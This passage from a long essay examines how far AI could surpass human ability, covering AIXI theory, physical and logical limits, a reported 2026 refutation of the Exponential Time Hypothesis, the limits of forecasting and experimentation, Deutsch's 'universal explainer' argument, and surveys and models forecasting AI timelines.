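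AIXI is also the best agent only on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty banknotes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says "yes" gets the note for each of the first twelve, but on the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes". After twelve rewards, "yes" is still the intelligent answer, and a fool who says "no" survives by luck. A superior system would sometimes lose to people in the same way, so a single hand-picked failure is weak evidence about its ability.

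The theory still says something about real systems. The Legg–Hutter scale has no special point at the human level, so nothing in the theory suggests that progress should stop there. The theory also shows how little data an ideal learner would need. If the observations are a series of yes-or-no events, the squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to no more than

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

over an infinite series. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is about 350, so the errors must eventually become tiny. Current models learn from trillions of words. They may therefore have a great deal of room to learn from less, though AIXI achieves its efficiency only by using unlimited computing power.

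A specialised system can still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks becomes very broad. AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world. It models only computable environments, and since AIXI itself isn't computable, these exclude any environment that contains it. A 2025 extension of the theory allows for agents that reason about themselves and one another.

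Genewein and colleagues also see a resemblance between AIXI and current AI. Training a large model to predict text is a limited form of AIXI's prediction, and software that lets the model plan and act supplies the rest. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could reach superintelligence, but call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. Their caution seems right, because we can't infer how good a method can get with limited computing power from the fact that it would be ideal with unlimited computing power.

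### Limits from physics

Genewein and colleagues list four physical limits on any computer. The figures for the brain are rough estimates.

| Limit | Maximum | The human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Signals travel at 300,000 kilometres a second | The fastest nerve signals travel at about 0.1 kilometres a second |
| Landauer's principle | 20 watts can erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature | Uses 20 watts for perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second |
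| Bremermann's limit | One kilogram of matter can process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second | Perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Bekenstein bound | An object of the brain's size and mass can hold about 10⁴² bits | Perhaps 10¹⁶ bits |

The brain is very efficient compared with today's computers, but it is still far from these limits. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7,000 times as many operations as it performs. Light travels 450 kilometres in the roughly 1.5 milliseconds a nerve signal takes to cross the brain, so a machine the size of a small country could exchange signals across its full width as quickly as a brain does.

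No engineer knows how to build a computer near these limits, so we can't use the limits to predict how capable AI will become. But they do show that physics doesn't cap thought near the human level. Physics may restrict action more than thought. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically unreachable, and others take a lot of time and energy to produce. Genewein and colleagues add that general limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement is possible. We can't tell from the table, for example, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

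### Limits from logic

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a program H could always tell.
2. Write a program D that reads a program's code and asks H whether that program will stop when it reads its own code. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.
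3. Run D on its own code. D does the opposite of whatever H answered, so H was wrong.

In a related result from 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable if it covers ordinary arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. A superintelligence could add more axioms, but the new set would also leave some true statements unprovable.

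These theorems are proven, so no AI can ever be omniscient. But they barely affect how AI compares with people, because people can't solve the halting problem either. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, people could have abilities that no program can match. Most researchers assume that computers can simulate all physical processes, and AI's recent proofs make it harder to argue that mathematical insight is beyond a program.

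### A presumed barrier that fell

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Its central example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, too many to try one by one. Programmers can translate many scheduling and design problems into 3-SAT, so a fast method for it would be widely useful.

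In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, where c is a fixed number above zero. If it is true, better algorithms could reduce c, but not to zero. Theorists derived hundreds of other limits from this assumption.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks the limit, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

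2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

If we set the constant hidden by the O to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is n times log log n / √log n. The factor multiplying n is 1 for a formula with 2¹⁶ variables, 1/2 for one with 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 for one with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It tends to zero as n grows, which contradicts ETH.

Researchers had never proved ETH, and they trusted assumptions like it largely because many talented people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives this as a reason for believing several similar conjectures, while noting that it isn't mathematical evidence. For ETH, decades of failure turned out to reflect the researchers' limits rather than the problem's. People could still understand the answer, though. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes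 another that appeared within about a month.

The practical gain is zero. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) reports that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) used Claude models to investigate whether a better version of Anthropic's algorithm would help. Under a simplified estimate of the computation required, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

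Most of the surrounding theory also still holds in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990 and states that no algorithm can solve every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. The paper proves that many limits based on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with a tiny loss. For example, where ETH ruled out an exponent much smaller than n, the older hypothesis still rules out n^0.99, which is about 933 when n is 1,000.

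The largest question, whether P equals NP, remains open. P equals NP if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Almost all theorists believe it can't. The October algorithms don't advance other famous problems in this family, such as finding the shortest route through n cities, for which the best known methods still take about 2ⁿ steps. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own. He also admits that four years earlier he failed to imagine AI finding proofs like his own.

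Even if P doesn't equal NP, this may restrict AI less than it seems, because such limits concern the hardest cases and exact answers. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without finding the shortest one, and existing programs solve many 3-SAT formulas with millions of variables. A superior system could beat people on such problems by finding better heuristics, without breaking any theoretical limit.

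### How far ahead anyone can predict

Small errors in measuring the weather grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose that they double every two days. If a new set of instruments reduces the initial error by a factor F, the forecast stays useful for an extra

2 × log₂(F) days

Measurements 1,000 times better would add about 20 days to the forecast, because an error that doubles every two days takes about 20 days to grow 1,000-fold. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. A perfect computer wouldn't help, because the data don't contain the missing information.

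This calculation is idealised, and real weather is less predictable. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, double much faster than errors in a large storm system. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in smaller and faster features, so each improvement adds less time. If the first halving of the error added two days, the next one day and the next half a day, the total gain could never exceed

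2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 days

Meteorologists commonly put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks.

Neil Lawrence argues that such limits on prediction also limit intelligence, since the quality of a decision depends on the forecast behind it. Kaj Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that people may be far from these limits even if they are real. Weather forecasting supports both arguments. There is a limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, but they have extended their useful range by about a day per decade, so they hadn't reached it.

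Human affairs are harder to judge, because nobody knows how fast errors in political forecasts grow. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's first long study, experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. But Tetlock's later project found what he called superforecasters, who beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

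The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each outcome. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always giving 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Evidently it was possible to forecast better than ordinary experts, and a fairly simple set of habits was enough to achieve some of that improvement.

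How much room remains depends on how random the events are. If an event has a true probability of p, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of

2p(1 − p)

This is 0.18 for p = 0.9 and 0.5 for p = 0.5. But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has only the polls may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, while someone who has read every local newspaper may be nearly certain of the result. An AI system could therefore forecast better than people by reading more, even if it reasoned no better, though reading wouldn't reveal a decision that a president hasn't made yet.

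### Narayanan and Kapoor's test cases

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They point out that people today have the same kind of brain as their ancestors but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they don't expect people who use it to fall hopelessly behind it.

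They also expect AI to far outperform humans in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, such as chess. In many other tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from randomness that nobody can remove, and skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions can be tested.

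The forecasting prediction was still holding in late 2025, but only narrowly. In ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people predict economic figures and other events as well as political ones. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 on a version of the Brier scale, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A linear extrapolation of the models' past scores had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the startup Mantic came eighth against mostly human competitors.

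Several generations of models have appeared since these contests, and the newer ones may well match the human forecasters. That alone wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people. To refute them, models would have to beat teams of superforecasters by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, and the teams should have search tools too. The contest would need hundreds of questions, because many individual forecasts turn out right or wrong by luck.

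In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because the opponents were trained and the donors gave real money, this is strong evidence that skilled human persuaders are not near the limit of persuasive ability.

The study doesn't directly refute the prediction, however, because it didn't measure whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interest. Giving to charity costs money, but most donors are glad to have given. People are much harder to persuade to hand their savings to a fraudster or betray an employer. Still, the study undermines the reasoning behind the prediction. If AI can outperform professionals by that much at ordinary persuasion, it would be surprising if it couldn't outperform them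 at all at the harmful kind. Researchers can't ethically test this by harming people, so the prediction may stay unsettled until there is evidence from real frauds.

The year's mathematical results also count against the view that few tasks leave AI much room to surpass people. They don't contradict the argument about randomness, because a proof involves no luck. A reasonable version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be that AI can far surpass people when the answer follows from information it already has, but by much less when the outcome depends on chance.

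### The pace of experiments

Researchers in empirical disciplines often have to wait for experiments or real-world events to produce data, and extra copies of an AI system don't shorten the wait. A superior system could still learn faster by choosing better experiments.

Suppose a crop disease has 1,000 possible causes, and each experiment takes a month. Testing the causes one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. If each experiment can instead rule out half of the remaining causes, ten experiments are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Researchers could even finish in a month by numbering the causes in binary and running all ten experiments at once, each to find one digit of the actual cause's number.

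In the worst case, an experiment with a yes-or-no result rules out at most half of the possibilities, so no intelligence could guarantee an answer in fewer than ten experiments. Nor could any intelligence get the answer in less than a month, because one experiment takes that long. Real experiments also have errors, and scientists often can't design one that tests half of the causes at once. But the example shows that much of the delay in a slow science may come from choosing experiments poorly rather than from the time each one takes.

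Clinical trials are harder to shorten. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the illness in the trial and d is the difference the doctors want to detect. If a drug cuts the yearly rate of heart attacks from 4% to 3%, each group needs about 5,400 people for a one-year trial. Now suppose that an AI system can pick out patients with twice the usual risk. The drug would cut their rate from 8% to 6%, and about 2,600 people per group would be enough. The hospital could recruit them sooner, but it would still have to follow them for a year.

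Doctors can finish a drug trial sooner by measuring an early sign of the illness instead of the illness itself, but this is risky. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial found in 1989 that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die. An AI system with a better understanding of the heart might choose a more reliable early sign, but someone would first have to check it against actual deaths. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, the first patients have to take the drug for ten years before anyone can observe it.

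Construction adds another delay. Physicists took about a decade to build the Large Hadron Collider, which they used to find the Higgs particle. AI could improve the design and direct robots, but concrete still has to set and factories have to make the parts. AI could also get more out of existing instruments and data, as the Claude agents did when they searched old DNA databases for enzymes.

These delays limit how fast a discipline can advance, but they don't prevent an AI from surpassing people in it, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. A system that chose better experiments and drew better conclusions from them would be superior to the best biologists even if both had to wait three weeks for every result.

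### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no machine could surpass people in kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program too, so people have the same universality.
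3. People can also create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks that this ability has no built-in limit, which makes people "universal explainers".
4. An AI system could therefore never understand something that people could not. It could only be faster or have more memory, and people can use computers to gain both.

The first two steps are sound, but the third is a conjecture. Following a program takes only patience, while finding a good explanation means picking it out from an enormous number of bad ones. A mind that could state any possible explanation might still not guess the right one in a lifetime. If Deutsch is right, though, people should be able to understand any discovery an AI system makes, given a good enough explanation. That would also cast doubt on Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, one as far above people as people are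 above other animals.

AI could outperform people by a wide margin, because speed, memory and efficiency decide most real contests. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person doing one calculation a second would need more than 30 million years to match one second of the chip's work. Memory makes a similar difference. Someone reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at five seconds a line would need almost 12 working years, and would have forgotten the beginning by the time they finished.

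Efficiency may matter most. If one scientist needs ten experiments to find an explanation and another needs a thousand, both can find it in principle, but the second may not finish within a career. Deutsch replies that people can use computers too, but this works only while the people are adding something. A chess player who copies Stockfish's moves plays at Stockfish's level, but the player's universal ability to explain contributes nothing to the result.

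## What forecasters and researchers expect

In many fields, performance well above human ability is possible, but researchers disagree by decades about when AI will reach it, and some doubt that it will. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows its development. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for a somewhat different milestone. Some of the gap comes from how forecasters word their questions, but most comes from different assumptions about how AI improves.

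### Four positions and their premises

Forecasts depend partly on how much extra computing power improves ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, exponential growth in compute will produce only steady progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially, and a strong feedback loop in AI research could make it grow faster still. They consider the question open. People also disagree about whether gains will spread to fields where work is hard to check, and about how far AI could surpass humans in those fields.

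Those who expect fast and broad gains think AI will soon do all AI research, that this feedback loop will keep accelerating, and that the resulting systems will be able to learn any discipline. Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, hold this view. Mowshowitz comes close to it, saying that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Many who hold this view add that superintelligence would transform society almost at once, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, as Williams describes it. That is a separate claim, because a system could outperform every doctor years before hospitals reorganised around it.

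Those who expect broad but slow gains think AI will eventually lead in most fields, but that experiments, chips and increasingly scarce ideas will hold it back. Naam's calculation that the research loop is too weak to sustain itself supports this view. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a more practical reason. When an interviewer asked what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors did.

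Narayanan and Kapoor expect limited gains, because they think chance leaves AI little room to outperform skilled people in many real-world tasks. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the policy researcher Séb Krier. They accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle reproduce human abilities, but they doubt the predicted speed and scale of change. Williams is broadly sympathetic and adds that changes this large are rare, so predicting one requires strong evidence. But he concedes that none of the sceptics' arguments is conclusive, and that the best of them give no reason to doubt the direction in which AI is heading.

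Others reject the question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that people and machines can be ranked on one scale of intelligence, and Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues would drop generality as a goal. Their objections matter most while AI is better than people in some fields and worse in others.

The table shows what each position implies. Few people who hold these views have published dated predictions for every field, so most entries are inferences from their arguments.

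| Position | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and broad gains | AI does AI research without people, and quite possibly outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI is far ahead of the best people in almost every discipline, including law and history |
| Broad but slow gains | AI reliably finishes day-long software tasks, but people still direct research | AI leads in more professions, but good human professionals still do better in many |
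| Bounded gains | AI's lead grows in mathematics and programming, but not in predicting elections | AI's lead has levelled off wherever chance decides much of the result, despite far more computing power |
| Ill-defined question | AI still combines superhuman skills with strange errors, so any overall ranking depends on the weights | Specialised systems beat general ones at most valuable tasks |

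More successes in mathematics would do little to resolve the disagreement, because all four camps can expect them. Results in medicine, law or political forecasting would be much more informative.

### How wording changes the date

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in what was then the largest survey of its kind. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2116.

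These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would choose to do, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference. Perhaps respondents pictured puzzles and office chores when asked about tasks, but nurses and judges when asked about occupations. The change in wording moved the date by more than most forecasters' whole range of uncertainty.

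The answers were also unstable, since a year earlier the median answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before anyone had released a model trained to reason step by step.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

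The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, an expert with these views reaches even odds only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Halfway between the 50% and 75% dates is about 2057. On the other hand, the same expert gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, that the milestone arrives by 2039. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

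The definition also affects the comparison with Lifland and colleagues. The panel's standard of skill is lower, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is well short of the best. But its definition is stricter in other ways, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date, and so is a high price. These conditions might explain several years of the difference, but probably not two decades.

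The institute collected the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR reported its findings at Anthropic. Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

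The median expert also gave even odds that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. AI may have reached that level already. METR's November estimate of the 50% success horizon was about a working week. The 80% horizon has recently been about a fifth as long, which by a rough calculation would make it about eight hours.

A forecaster could be wrong about software and still be right that AI will take until 2050 to master every profession. But the panel had been revising its views slowly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means an event as important as the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. They gave the top two levels a combined chance of 35%.

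### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US adults when AI would be able to do various tasks. Of the staff who responded, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

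The surveys took place in August 2026. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll and 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel. When the polling company repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% figure had risen to 44%. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. It came shortly after the Navier–Stokes result, but nobody has shown that the result caused it.

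Response bias could affect both figures. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%, which would widen the gap. Staff who are excited about AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the staff who didn't reply agreed, non-response alone could close the gap only if fewer than about 43% had replied, since 39 is about 43% of 91.

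The choice of employer probably matters more. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and may own shares that gain value if they are right. Staff also use unreleased models, so they may know more. Sacher and colleagues favour the explanation that the two groups have had different experiences with AI. Among those who use it at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the adults say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. The survey can't establish whether the staff are better informed or more optimistic.

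Even the 91% says little about general superiority. A system could make one Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be a mediocre judge.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which a company automates its programming and reaches superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, and that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028.

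The AI Futures Model turns this story into equations. Its main milestones before superintelligence are:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

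TED-AI has the coverage that general superiority requires, but it could be ahead by only a small margin.

To date the Automated Coder, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. In August Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

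log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

and leads to spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The full model also allows the doublings to get shorter. As checks, the forecasters extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and got similar dates.

Automated programming isn't enough to automate research, because someone has to decide which experiments to run on scarce chips. The forecasters behind the model call this skill research taste, and they think a top researcher's taste is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. As AI's taste improves, each chip yields more progress. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste and programming together make human researchers unnecessary. Better software then raises effective compute, and the forecasters assume that each tenfold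 rise in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August they also accounted for the need to train a new model before a company can benefit from better software, which makes an extremely fast intelligence explosion less likely.

The step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI is the most questionable. The model represents a system's general ability largely by one number, so progress in AI research carries over to law and medicine almost automatically. Evidence from training suggests this transfer is often partial. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is becoming harder to defend.

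The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. By November, all the contributors to the group's latest update thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

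METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of that doubling, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, or 1.74). That speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

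The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from data about the same company, and outsiders can't check METR's 80%. The February date is especially uncertain. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The forecasters therefore got the date from a small and unusual set of simulated futures, from a model that had just failed to predict the present. They acknowledge the failure and haven't settled on an explanation. Such a large surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but also a reason to trust the model's exact dates less.

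### The record of past forecasts

Some early researchers expected much faster progress than occurred. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reviewed its 2022 tournament, which included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first forecasts from the institute's current panel. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed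 an outcome he had thought plausible.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
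| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Possibly an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, because an event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times, and people remember the striking misses. But the two forecasts that proved too slow were both about mathematics, which suits AI training unusually well. People who base their expectations on AI's progress in everyday work are therefore likely to be surprised again by its progress in mathematics.

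In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* was about 65% of the predicted pace. AI was contributing much less to software research than they had expected, partly because they had overestimated its contribution at the start. By August they had raised the overall figure to 70–90%, and by November they thought AI's effect on the speed of research was ahead of schedule.

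Kokotajlo's longer record is good. In 2021 he published a scenario of the next five years of AI, which Williams judges to be surprisingly accurate so far. However, people did nearly all the research in those years. The boldest predictions in *AI 2027* concern what happens once AI takes over that work, and nobody can check them yet.
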